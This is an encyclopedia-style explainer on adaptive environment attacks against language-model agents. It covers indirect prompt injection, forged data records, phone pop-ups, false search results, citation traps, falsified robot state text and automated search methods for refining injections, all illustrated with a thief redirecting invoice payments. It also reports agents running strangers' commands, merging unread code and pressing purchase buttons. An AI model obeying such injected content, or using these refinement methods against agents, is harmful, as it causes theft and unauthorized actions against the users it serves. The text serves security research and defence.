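# Black-box adaptive environment attacks on language-model agents

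## What is a black-box adaptive environment attack?

In a black-box adaptive environment attack, an attacker changes what an AI agent will read, watches how the agent behaves, and revises the change until the agent does something unsafe. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as opening a file or making a payment, and reads the result. The attacker acts only on the agent's environment, which is everything outside the model that the agent can read or change, including web pages, files, tools, screens and stored memory.

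Most published attacks of this kind use indirect prompt injection, which places instructions in content that an agent reads while it works for a benign user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept. Researchers already knew about prompt injection but had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot that fetches web pages or reads email takes in text from strangers, who can therefore steer it without talking to it directly. They demonstrated this on Bing's GPT-4-powered chat and on code-completion tools. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) reports a wide consensus that indirect prompt injection is now the leading security threat to AI agents.

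### The agent loop

For example, a small firm might use an assistant to pay invoices that suppliers upload to a shared folder. The bookkeeper asks the assistant to pay whatever has come in. This request is the user task, q. The assistant's first action, a₁, lists the folder's contents, and the environment returns an observation, o₁, showing one new file. The assistant opens the file (a₂) and receives a supplier's name, an amount and an account number (o₂). It calls the bank's payment tool with those details (a₃), receives a confirmation (o₃), and reports to the bookkeeper (a₄). The last action contains no tool call, so the loop stops. The full record, τ = (q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, a₃, o₃, a₄), is the trajectory.

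He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, a study of how to train agents against injections, give the general form. With the symbols slightly simplified, the model reads the following before step t:

Hₜ = (s, q, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

Here s is the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. The model then draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on Hₜ. Every observation stays in the history, so a file the assistant opened at step 2 can still influence a payment at step 9. Because the model samples its actions, the same folder can lead to a correct payment on one run and a wrong one on the next, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of how the assistant usually behaves.

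### Why data can steer the agent

Although Hₜ is written as a list with a separate entry for each speaker, the model receives it as one continuous sequence of tokens. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that the surrounding software joins the entries and adds special markers to show which text came from the operator, the user or a tool. Nothing in the network's architecture keeps these parts separate. The text of the invoice passes through the same attention mechanism as the bookkeeper's request, and a model trained to follow instructions is apt to follow them wherever they appear.

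Older software had a similar problem, SQL injection, and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the form's contents as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent protection, because a model only predicts the next token and does not distinguish data from instructions. The article instead compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an unprivileged party tricks into acting on its behalf, and calls language models "inherently confusable".

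Even a cleaner separation inside the model would not settle every case, because whether a line is an attack can depend on what the user asked for and who wrote the line. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that asks the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. If the user wanted a summary, the agent should treat that line as material to summarize. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the line is a legitimate command. The same request for confidential figures may be routine from a colleague and an attack from an outsider. Invoices are difficult because they are requests to send money to an account, so the agent cannot disregard everything in the file that tells it where to pay.

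The agent's exposure therefore depends partly on how much the user leaves to the file. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts user requests by this property. Some requests name the action and all its details, as when a user dictates a new postal address. The bookkeeper's request names the action but leaves the payee and the amount to the file. Others leave the action open as well, as when a user tells the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list at a web address. With no defence, one fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of the cases where the user had left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more precise kinds of request.

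### From a static attack to an adaptive one

Now suppose that a stranger can upload to the shared folder and adds a document containing text meant to make the assistant send a payment to the stranger's account. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, write this attack as e′ = Inject(e, ℓ, δ). The attacker inserts an instruction δ at a location ℓ in the environment e, and the agent then produces a different trajectory τ′ in the altered environment e′. The attacker may alter emails, documents or database records, but not the user's request, the system prompt, the code of the tools or the model's parameters. The attacker must be able to write to the location, and the agent must read it during its task.

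An attack is static if the stranger writes the text in advance and never changes it. When the assistant opens the file on Friday, it either makes the bad payment or ignores the text and pays the real supplier. If it pays the real supplier, the attack has failed and nothing further happens.

When no money arrives, an adaptive attacker rewrites the document, uploads the new version and waits for the next payment run. Let xₖ be the injection in round k and fₖ be whatever the attacker learns from that round. The attacker chooses xₖ₊₁ using the full history x₁, f₁, …, xₖ, fₖ. The bookkeeper's task and the attacker's goal stay the same between rounds. In *IterInject* (2026), a study of one such method, the attacker tries to maximise the probability that the agent performs the target action at any step of its trajectory. Counting any step favours the attacker, since one bad payment in a run of forty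 correct actions is enough.

The attacker has to solve a search problem by trial and error. Classical attacks on neural networks compute a gradient, which shows how a small change to the input would change the output. He et al. note that these methods do not carry over directly to agents, because an agent alternates between generating text and calling tools, and a gradient cannot pass through a tool call. Lacking access to the weights may therefore be less of a handicap than one would expect. When Hofer et al. adapted a gradient method to agents, a black-box search did substantially better.

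### What the attacker knows and sees

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture and parameters, and can observe its internal states and compute gradients. The other two levels are black-box, meaning that the attacker can only send inputs and see what the model returns. At the first of these levels, the attacker gets the model's scores, such as the probability it assigned to each possible answer. At the second, the attacker sees only the final output.

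The term "black-box" also leaves open how much the attacker knows about everything around the model. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a black-box attacker as one with minimal knowledge of the system, sometimes none, and uses "gray-box" for the range between that and full knowledge. Work on agents rarely fits this scale. Hofer and colleagues treat access to the model and knowledge of the target as separate axes. Their black-box attacker has no access to the weights but knows the agent's prompt templates and tool definitions, and in one version of the attack also knows the exact user task. The black-box attacker of Ma and colleagues knows neither what the user will ask nor which defence, if any, is running. Success rates from these two settings measure different things, even though both papers can fairly use the same label.

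Feedback varies just as widely. The attacking model in Hofer and colleagues' experiments gets detailed feedback. After each attempt, it receives the agent's full reply, any tool calls the attempt triggered, and a score from 1 to 10 from a second model that judges how far the agent went along with the injection. The score rewards partial progress, so the attacker can distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. In *IterInject*, the attacker can see the agent's visible trajectory but not the system prompt or the user's instruction. *JevBreak* (2026) covers language models that make decisions, such as which team should handle a complaint or whether a message is an attack, and give a probability for each possible answer. The operator needs these probabilities to set a threshold, but an attacker can also use them to check whether the last edit helped.

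Ma and colleagues allow the least. Their attacker learns only about successes, and their illustration happens to be a payment: someone who redirects money to their own account cannot know how often the attempt failed, but can easily count how often it worked. They score an injection x over a set C of user requests that all lead the agent to read the same piece of content:

S(x) = Σ 1[the agent carries out the attacker's goal in case c, given x], summed over every c in C

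The bracket equals 1 if the attack works in that case and 0 otherwise. Unlike a single yes or no, a count distinguishes an injection that worked once by luck from one that works reliably. It also fits the situation of an attacker who plants one document and cannot tailor it to each reader.

The invoice thief would realistically get only this sparse signal, because the thief sees a bank balance and not the assistant's reasoning. Richer feedback requires something like a private copy of the target to practise on, so experiments that grant it are better evidence that a weakness exists than of how easily a stranger would find it. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume an attacker with ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Repeated attempts also risk detection, which laboratory tests usually leave out. David C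 expects that real attackers will have to refine their attacks, and advises operators to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of this.

### Two meanings of "adaptive"

The literature uses "adaptive" in two senses. Machine-learning researchers usually mean an attack designed with knowledge of the defence in place. Security researchers more often mean an attack refined by repeatedly interacting with the target. He and colleagues call the first kind defence-adaptive and the second iterative-adaptive.

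The machine-learning sense of "adaptive" comes from research on adversarial images. From 2013 onwards, researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. Many defences followed, and many were broken soon after publication because their inventors had tested them only against fixed or weak attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argued that a proposal for a defence should include an attempt to break it with an adaptive attack, which an adversary builds after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported that the share of new defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all three years later. But they also circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined,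 even though almost all of these came with an adaptive evaluation.

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot this lesson when they turned to language models and went back to testing defences on fixed lists of known attack prompts. They add that algorithms needing little compute found attacks on image classifiers better than any human could, but that the automated methods for attacking language models, as of 2025, were slow and needed a lot of compute, and skilled people routinely beat them.

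The two senses are independent. A designer who studies a defence and writes a single attack for it, without ever revising it, is being defence-adaptive but not iterative. The invoice thief who keeps rewriting a document without knowing what protects the assistant is iterative but not defence-adaptive. Many evaluations combine the two, including those of He and colleagues, whose attacker knows the defence and may also query the agent repeatedly. Confusing the two senses causes misunderstandings. NIST classes adaptive attacks as white-box because it uses "adaptive" to mean that the attacker knows the defences, which makes "black-box adaptive" sound like a contradiction. Tramèr and colleagues insisted that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", but they were referring to working out how a particular defence might fail. Ma and colleagues automated adaptive attacks in the iterative sense, with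 a system that revises an injection based on its results.

The distinction becomes less clear once the attacker can make enough attempts. Ma and colleagues observe that when a defence is running inside the target, every trial also tests the injection against that defence. The surviving injections end up specialised to the defence, even if the attacker never learns what it is. Experience with images gives some reason to doubt that blind search finds everything an informed designer would.

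### How it differs from jailbreaking and poisoning

Jailbreaking is the better-known attack on language models, and many of the search methods used in environment attacks come from it. In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and wants the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, so the model can defend itself completely by refusing. He et al. explain why refusal is not enough against an environment attack. The bookkeeper's request is legitimate, and the malicious text arrives mixed with information the assistant needs. If the assistant stops work at the first suspicious line, it avoids sending money to the thief but also fails to pay the suppliers. It has to ignore the injection and keep using the rest of what it read. A jailbreaker needs the model to write a certain kind of text, while an environment attacker usually needs a specific tool call with the right arguments, possibly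 after several intermediate steps.

Other attacks change the model itself. NIST describes attackers who put poisoned examples into the training data, or who gain control of the parameters and add a hidden trigger. These attacks need access before deployment or to the training process, and the damage stays in the weights. An environment attack leaves the weights unchanged, so deleting the stranger's document from the folder normally restores the assistant's behaviour. But if the document leads the assistant to save a false rule about payments to memory, the rule can outlive the document and, as Chang and colleagues warn, come back in a later session looking like trusted guidance. This is still an environment attack because the memory is outside the model.

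### Measuring attacks, and AgentDojo

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. ASR alone is easy to game, since an assistant that never pays anyone has an ASR of zero on attacks that seek a payment. Researchers also report utility, the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the agent completes, both with no attack present (benign utility) and with the injection in place (utility under attack).

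ASR and utility under attack do not have to add up to 100%, because the assistant may pay both the supplier and the thief, or neither. Papers differ on how to count the double payment. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) credits the agent with utility under attack only if it solves the user's task without adversarial side effects. *SecOPD* (2026), a study of a training defence, scores the user's task and the attacker's task separately and notes that both can succeed in the same run.

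For an adaptive attack, the ASR also depends on the attack budget, which is the number of attempts or amount of computation the attacker may use on each target. An ASR reported without this budget is weak evidence of how safe an agent is. Ma and colleagues allow six rounds of revision, while the searches that He and colleagues run can take hundreds of queries per task. The ASR also depends on how successes are counted. Against GPT-5, the black-box search of Hofer and colleagues had an ASR of about 5%, but 30% when they counted a case as broken if any of four independent attempts succeeded.

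Many of the numbers in this field come from AgentDojo, a test suite that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has working tools and a stored state that the agent's actions change. A user task is an ordinary request. For example, one banking task is to pay a bill stored in a text file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as moving money to the attacker's account. Placeholders mark the spots in emails, files and web pages where outside text could plausibly appear, and the attack being tested fills them. When the agent stops, code checks the final state to see whether the attacker's goal was achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language-model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

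Each AgentDojo test case pairs a user task with an injection task from the same setting. The first version had 97 user tasks and 629 such pairs. Version 1.2.1 has 949 pairs, and *SecOPD* attributes the whole increase to the workspace setting, which grew from 240 pairs to 560. That setting is now well over half of the suite, so an overall score mostly reflects how an agent handles office tasks.

The larger problem is how people use the suite. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that AgentDojo was "not meant to be a static benchmark" and made it simple to add new attacks. But it also shipped with a hand-written, general-purpose attack, and many later papers tested only that one. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that a single language model filtering the tools' output cut this attack's ASR on GPT-4o from about 58% to zero. They proposed the filter as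 a defence, but also took the result as a sign that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism of five benchmarks, including AgentDojo. It argues that their tasks depend so little on what the agent finds along the way that an attacker can succeed with a ready-made template, without adapting. When they released the suite, Debenedetti and colleagues had already warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one specific attack but is not robust.

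## Which parts of an agent's surroundings can an attacker change?

AgentDojo places its attacks in only a few spots, such as the body of an email. A working agent reads from many more places, such as screens, search results, tool descriptions, its own saved notes and, if it controls a robot, a text description of the room. These places differ in who can write to them and how much the agent trusts them. Anyone can write the body of an email, but developers now train agents to distrust commands in it. The sender's address is harder to fake, and agents trust it more.

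### Instructing the agent or misleading it

The invoice thief could upload a document containing a command to make a payment, or an invoice that looks like a real supplier's but carries the thief's account number. An assistant that follows the command abandons the task the bookkeeper gave it. The false invoice contains no command, so the assistant does what the bookkeeper asked but pays the wrong person because it relies on a false account number.

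Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, give a formal version of this distinction for one kind of misleading content. They divide what the model M reads into instructions I, trusted data T and untrusted data U. Trusted data comes from the tool itself, like the sender's address that a mail system attaches to a message. Untrusted data is whatever outsiders can write, like the message body. The attacker can only add text A to U. With the notation slightly simplified, an instruction injection succeeds when

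M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I + A, T, U)

so that the model behaves as if the user or operator had written A. What Choi and colleagues call agent data injection succeeds when

M(I, T, U + A) ≈ M(I, T + A, U)

so that the model behaves as if the mail system had supplied A. The attacker lays out the text so that the model mistakes part of a message's body for a separate record with its own sender. The mail software still parses the message correctly, and only the model misreads it.

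This definition is narrower than deception in general. If the assistant reads the false invoice as an ordinary upload from an unknown person and believes it anyway, the invoice has not passed for trusted data. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies deception in the wider sense, which it calls environmental deception. The attacks in the paper supply false evidence rather than commands, and the agent accepts the evidence without being told to.

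An agent that resists injected commands can still be deceived by injected data. Choi and colleagues ran both kinds of attack in AgentDojo on an agent using GPT-5.2. With no added defence, 0.2% of 935 instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. A filter trained to spot injected instructions flagged about a third of the instruction injections and none of the data injections. One strict defence stopped every attack but cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. Under the other defences they tried, between 22% and 50% of data injections succeeded.

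The comparison probably overstates the gap, because the instruction injections came with the test suite, while Choi and colleagues wrote the data injections for this experiment. The search by Hofer and colleagues had a success rate far above 0.2% against the slightly older GPT-5. Even so, an agent that ignores nearly every stock command but accepts half of the forged records has learned to resist one form of attack without learning to judge which content to trust.

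### Text in emails, pages and documents

Text is the easiest part of an agent's surroundings for an attacker to change. An attacker can send an email, review a product or comment on a public software project without breaking into any system. The agent uses this text in its task and relies on the labels around it, such as the author's name or role, to decide how much to trust it.

Choi and colleagues showed on commercial products that these labels protect less than they appear to. In one demonstration, a user asks a browsing agent to summarize a product's reviews, and one review causes the agent to press the buy button while trying to open more reviews. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. It failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random identifiers that an attacker cannot predict.

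Two other demonstrations worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In the first, a developer tells the agent to apply only a fix that the project's maintainer recommends, but the agent mistakes a stranger's comment for the maintainer's and runs the stranger's command on the developer's machine. In the second, a developer asks the agent to review a proposed code change. The agent wrongly concludes from the change's description that it has already inspected the code, so it merges the code without reading it.

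The coding agents asked for approval before acting, but they repeated their own mistake in the explanation they showed the user. A developer who reads that "the maintainer" recommended a command has little reason to refuse it. Claude in Chrome also asked for approval but didn't name the button it was about to press.

These demonstrations show that the attack can work on real products, but not how often it does. Choi and colleagues measured frequency separately by testing six models outside any agent. The models accepted the forged data in 31% to 43% of cases in one common data format and in 33% to 100% of cases in listings of web-page elements. The attacker needs to know how a product lays out its data, which is easy to learn for open-source tools and harder for formats that never leave the vendor's servers.

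### Screens and pop-ups

Some agents operate a phone or computer as a person would, by looking at the screen and tapping or clicking. Whatever appears on the screen can influence them, including things that have nothing to do with the task. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile Probe*, compare the ways in which an outsider could put content in front of an agent on an Android phone:

- Text in an email, message or social-media post requires only the ability to publish it. It stays on the screen and can be long.
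- A fake dialog box inside an app requires the user to install a doctored copy of that app, such as an unofficial ad-free version.
- A window that floats above other apps requires a permission that Android does not grant by default.
- A notification requires no special access, but it disappears quickly and shows few words.
- A false app name or icon can mislead the agent only while it is choosing which app to open.

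The agent is likely to treat a message as something another person wrote, but to treat a dialog box as a request from the app or the phone itself, which it must answer before continuing.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *GhostEI-Bench*, tested what happens when such content appears in the middle of a task. Their benchmark has 110 cases on an Android emulator, a simulated phone. In 75 of them, a pop-up window or text message appears when the agent takes a predefined step, such as opening a certain app. They report a vulnerability rate, defined as

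(full attack successes + partial attack successes) / (all cases − ordinary failures)

where an ordinary failure is a case in which the agent fails the task without falling for the attack. GPT-5 had the lowest rate, 16.4%, and the other models, all from 2025 or earlier, ranged from 40% to 56%. The mid-task interruptions were the most successful type of attack. Explicit reasoning did not help: Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% with and without it, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 55% to 60%. The overall rates are only a rough measure of environment attacks, however. In 24 of the cases the user makes a harmful request, and in 11 more the danger is that the agent mishandles sensitive information already on the phone.

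Chen and colleagues fixed their pop-ups in advance, whereas *EVA* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) revises the wording according to how the agent reacts. The system shows the agent a pop-up and checks where it clicks. If the agent does not click the attacker's button, the system works out whether the agent rejected the pop-up or overlooked it, and rewrites the text accordingly. After enough successes, a model distils general rules from them. The system then uses these rules to write pop-ups for new situations without any feedback, so it adapts only while searching for wording that works.

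Lu and colleagues revised only the wording because a pilot experiment suggested that little else mattered. Changing a pop-up's position, size and colour made success rates vary by at most 6 percentage points on one model and 12 on another. Revising the text raised them from 16% to 68% on the first model and from 24% to 61% on the second. On average, the search took fewer than two rounds to turn a harmless pop-up into a successful one. The most effective pop-ups were worded as something the agent had to deal with before it could finish the user's task. Such a pop-up gives an instruction but works by misleading the agent about what the task requires, so instructing and misleading can overlap.

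The rule-based pop-ups succeeded in 59% to 85% of cases on average, depending on the agent. Four of the five agents were open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the fifth was GPT-4V, from 2023. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked the attacker's button, whether or not the click would have led to harm. Against GPT-4V in a copy of Gmail, the rule-based pop-ups did worse than the original, unrevised ones (19% against 26%). Lu and colleagues propose an "alignment paradox", in which safety training makes models more likely to obey anything that looks like a system message. Comparing five models that differ in size, maker and training cannot isolate that effect, and GPT-4V, which they single out for its extensive alignment training, was the third most susceptible of the five.

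Injected text can only work if the agent sees it, and phone agents often take different routes through the same task. Jin and colleagues built MobileProbe to address this. It first records the agent's trajectory as it does the task undisturbed. It then scores each screen where outside content could appear by how relevant the screen is to the attacker's goal, whether the agent is about to do something consequential there, and how close the agent's reasoning already is to what the attacker wants. MobileProbe places the injection on the highest-scoring screen and revises it over up to 15 trials.

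One study tested three agents on 83 attack cases in 12 apps. When a human expert chose a fixed place for the injection, the two agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro never reached it in 12% to 13% of cases. GUI-Owl, a small model that runs on the phone, missed it in 23%. A benchmark with fixed injection points would count these misses as resisted attacks, which would overstate resistance most for the agent that is worst at navigating. Choosing the place based on each agent's own trajectory cut the misses to between 4% and 6%.

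With places chosen this way, MobileProbe succeeded in 85% to 86% of cases on all three agents. Templates from earlier benchmarks, put in the same places, succeeded in 7% and 8% of cases on the Gemini agents and 35% on GUI-Owl. Without the rounds of revision, MobileProbe's success rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 28.5%. Good placement ensures the agent encounters the attack, but most of the success came from revising the text.

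Jin and colleagues count a fake dialog as successful if the agent taps "accept", but an attack through ordinary text succeeds only if it leads the agent to change something on the phone, for example by sending data to the attacker. The higher success rate of dialogs (89% to 96%, against 78% to 82% for text) is therefore weak evidence that dialogs are the more dangerous surface. When a text attack aims to stop the user's task, the test counts any failure of that task as a success. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about 45% of the tasks with no attack, so the attack may not have caused some of these failures. The testers also had full control of the emulator and could see complete trajectories, while a stranger who sends a message would have neither advantage.

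### Tool results

An agent also gets information from search engines, databases and other tools. Developers add these partly to keep the model from making things up, so the agent tends to treat what they return as evidence. Zhan and colleagues point out that this deference also makes an agent easier to deceive, particularly if it has no independent way to check the results.

Some researchers think an outsider can influence tool results most easily where a knowledge base accepts contributions from users, or where agents pick third-party tools by their descriptions. They consider web search harder to influence, since the attacker must get a page to rank well, and closed systems that use only fixed interfaces harder still.

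POTEMKIN, a program built to measure the effect, sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' results before the agent receives them. It was run about 11,000 times on five agents, built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could make up to ten tool calls per task.

One set of experiments put false passages in an agent's search results. The agent retrieved ten passages and had to judge whether a claim was true. Without false passages, the drift rate (the share of wrong verdicts among cases where the agent gave a verdict) was 7.9%. It rose to 40.2% with one false passage, 55.8% with three and 57.9% with five. Most of the increase came from the first false passage, so an attacker does not need to control the majority of the results. Passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents most often (54.8%), ahead of formal,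 citation-heavy ones (42.4%) and rumours (36.9%).

Zhan and colleagues also report that agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was cautious ("results suggest") as when it was confident. They warn that an attacker could suppress a true claim by hedging it. However, the published percentages imply only about ten errors on cautious claims and five on confident ones, across all five agents.

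The other set of experiments used structural traps. The agent had to review the literature on a topic by following citations through a real network of 9,878 papers. The researchers had added fake papers whose references led in a circle. The agent could be trapped just by following references, without accepting any particular claim. GPT-4o entered a trap in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. The length of the circle made little difference. Even when the fakes were obvious, with invented journals and other anomalies, GPT-4o fell for them in about half of its runs.

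| Agent | Wrong verdicts, no false passages | Wrong verdicts, 5 of 10 false | Runs that entered a trap | Runs that followed citations | Of those, entered a trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 58.0% | 94.6% | 201 of 448 | 99.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0% | 36.2% | 25.3% | 110 of 447 | 50.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 5.4% | 55.3% | 5.6% | 8 of 450 | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8% | 76.2% | 96.1% | 245 of 441 | 98.0% |
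| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7% | 66.2% | 74.7% | 297 of 443 | 95.6% |

Llama-3 looks the safest against traps, at 5.6%, but it hardly used its tools. It opened a paper and followed up references in only 8 of 450 runs, and it was caught in 7 of those 8. Zhan and colleagues recommend treating such an agent as untested. An agent that rarely engages with its environment gives an attacker few openings, but it also does little of the work its user wants, and it loses this protection when a task requires it to use its tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate also doubles, to 50.9%, if only the runs in which it followed citations are counted. This correction may overstate the rate, since an agent that follows a fake paper's references also counts as having engaged.

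Once inside a trap, most agents spent 44% to 73% of their retrievals on fake papers. They returned to the same fake papers two or more times in fewer than 1% of runs, although the abstract describes agents collapsing into "infinite loops". More often they went through the loop once, or cited a fake paper and moved on. For someone relying on the review, a fake citation may be worse than a few wasted steps.

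Zhan and colleagues' main conclusion is that resisting false content and resisting traps are separate abilities. They show that a statistical model trained to predict success in one kind of attack does little better than chance on the other. They also say that resistance to one often increases vulnerability to the other, but the table does not support this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest drift and, excluding Llama-3, the lowest rate of entering traps, while Qwen2.5 did worst on both.

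All five of these models are old. Zhan and colleagues repeated part of the test on five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though these are no longer the latest either. With five false passages, the average drift rate fell from 58.4% to 42.5%. The newer models entered traps in 72.7% of runs on average. Zhan and colleagues call this essentially unchanged, but that is true only if Llama-3 is left out of the original average. With Llama-3 included, the original average was about 59%, so the newer models did worse. The newer models did get out of traps sooner, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each used less than a fifth of their retrievals on fake papers.

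POTEMKIN also chooses its alterations before the run and does not revise them when an agent detects them. It therefore shows how far a false environment can mislead an agent when the attacker does not adapt, but not how much further an attacker could get by learning from each failure.

### Tool descriptions, skills and memory

Before an agent uses a tool, it reads a description of what the tool does and how to call it. Some agents also load skills, which are packages of written guidance for a particular kind of job. The publisher of the tool or skill typically supplies this text, and the agent treats it as part of its own setup. Because the text is meant to instruct the agent, a rule to ignore instructions in outside content is of little use, and the operator has to decide which publishers to trust.

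A dishonest publisher can also describe a tool in a way that makes an agent more likely to choose it, and then control every result the tool returns. Zhan and colleagues therefore rate agents that discover third-party tools among the easiest to attack. Much other research excludes this possibility. For example, Choi and colleagues assume that the tools are honest, and Mou and colleagues do not let their attacker change the tools' code. A low ASR under those assumptions is not evidence that an agent can safely install tools from strangers.

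Outsiders can rarely write to an agent's memory directly, but they can get the agent to do it for them, as when the invoice assistant saves the false payment rule. The agent then treats the entry as something it learned itself. The forged code review that Choi and colleagues demonstrated works similarly within a single task, because the agent treats a false record of its earlier actions as real. In both cases, the agent mistakes content from an untrusted document for its own experience.

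### State descriptions for robots

A language model that plans a robot's actions often receives only a text description of the robot's surroundings. Other software generates this description from camera images and sensor readings. It lists the objects present, where they are, what the robot can do with them, and whether the robot's last action worked. The planner treats this description as fact.

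*Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) changes these descriptions but not the user's request. The attacker starts with a fixed goal, such as making the robot pick up a tomato when the user has asked for bread. The attacker then rewrites only the entries relevant to that goal, keeps their format, and mentions only objects that are present. Liu, Wang and colleagues measured separately whether the planner adopted the attacker's goal and whether the robot carried it out. They counted only tasks that the agent completed without an attack.

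Across three simulated environments, a planner using DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the attacker's goal in 99.1% of cases, but the robot carried it out in only 45.8%. Some plans failed because an object was out of reach or the robot had skipped a necessary step. With GPT-5.6-luna and Qwen-3.6-Plus, the planner adopted the goal in 79% and 97% of cases respectively, and the robot carried it out in 46% to 48%. The physical world limits this kind of attack in a way that a bank's payment tool does not, but the same obstacles also make robots fail at legitimate tasks.

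Liu and colleagues also gave the planners the same goals as commands, which allows a direct comparison with false facts. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, commands changed the plan in 80% of cases, so false facts added less than 20 points. With GPT-5.6-luna in a simulated household, commands changed the plan in only 6.7% of cases, while false facts changed it in 47.6%. As in the AgentDojo experiment, the model that resisted commands well was still fairly easy to mislead. False facts worked much less often when they looked out of place. When the researchers put them in a type of entry where they did not belong, the share of cases in which they changed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's plan in the same household fell from 100% to 12.5%.

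In a small test, a user asked a real humanoid robot to walk a set route and return. False state text made it leave the route and walk towards a computer. But the robot's planner received no camera images, and the researchers typed the description of the room by hand. Throughout the study, they assume that the attacker can already alter the state text, for example through manipulated sensors or corrupted stored data, and do not show how an outsider would do so. The attack is also fixed in advance and does not adapt to the planner's responses. Agents trust state text almost completely, more than they trust an email or a product review, but far fewer strangers could realistically alter it.

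## How does the attacker search for a change that works?

An attacker who can write to a place the agent reads still has to find content that changes what the agent does. In most published methods, the attacker repeats five steps: proposing a candidate injection, trying it on the agent, scoring the outcome, selecting which candidates to build on, and updating whatever generates the next ones. The invoice thief does this by hand, rewriting a document after each payment run.

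Scoring is the hardest step, because a bare success or failure gives the attacker little idea of how to improve. Suppose each new candidate has a probability p of working. The probability that n independent candidates all fail is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each candidate change has a 1% chance of working, there is about a 37% chance that a hundred in a row will all fail, and the attacker cannot tell which came closest.

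Searching for a working injection is harder than searching for a jailbreak. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Learning to Inject* that a jailbreak search can track the probability that the model will begin its answer by agreeing, which rises gradually as the attack improves. An injection has to trigger a specific tool call, and a model can become more agreeable without getting any closer to making that call. The main methods differ in how they get more information from each attempt.

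### Scoring each candidate on many tasks

*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) adapts fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it altered inputs until something breaks. The attacker learns only whether each attempt succeeded, so AgentVigil tries each candidate on many tasks to get a success rate. Ma and colleagues' count of successes works on the same principle.

The search starts from a collection of templates taken from earlier research and online sources. In each round it picks one, and a small language model shortens it, expands it, rephrases it, imitates it or merges it with another. The new candidate x then gets a score:

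score(x) = w₁ · (share of tasks on which x works) + w₂ · (bonus for tasks that no earlier candidate had broken)

The weights w₁ and w₂ balance the two parts. The bonus rewards a candidate that rarely works but succeeds on tasks where every other candidate has failed.

If the search always built on the highest scorer, it could get stuck on variations of one idea. AgentVigil avoids this by recording in a tree which candidate came from which, and by choosing the next one with a rule from Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. In its usual form, the rule picks the candidate with the highest value of

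score(x) + c · √(ln N / n(x))

where N is the total number of visits so far, n(x) is the number of visits to x and its descendants, and c sets how much the search explores. The second term shrinks as the search spends time on a branch, so neglected branches eventually get a turn.

Wang, Siu and colleagues ran the search on 142 AgentDojo tasks against an agent using o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. AgentDojo's hand-written attacks succeeded on 38% of the tasks, the starting templates on 63%, and the injections found by the search on 71%. On VWA-adv, a benchmark of web tasks, the figures for an agent using GPT-4o were 36%, 54% and 70%. On both benchmarks, more than half of the improvement came from the better starting templates. The templates also helped the search progress further, since it stopped improving after about four rounds when it started from AgentDojo's own attacks.

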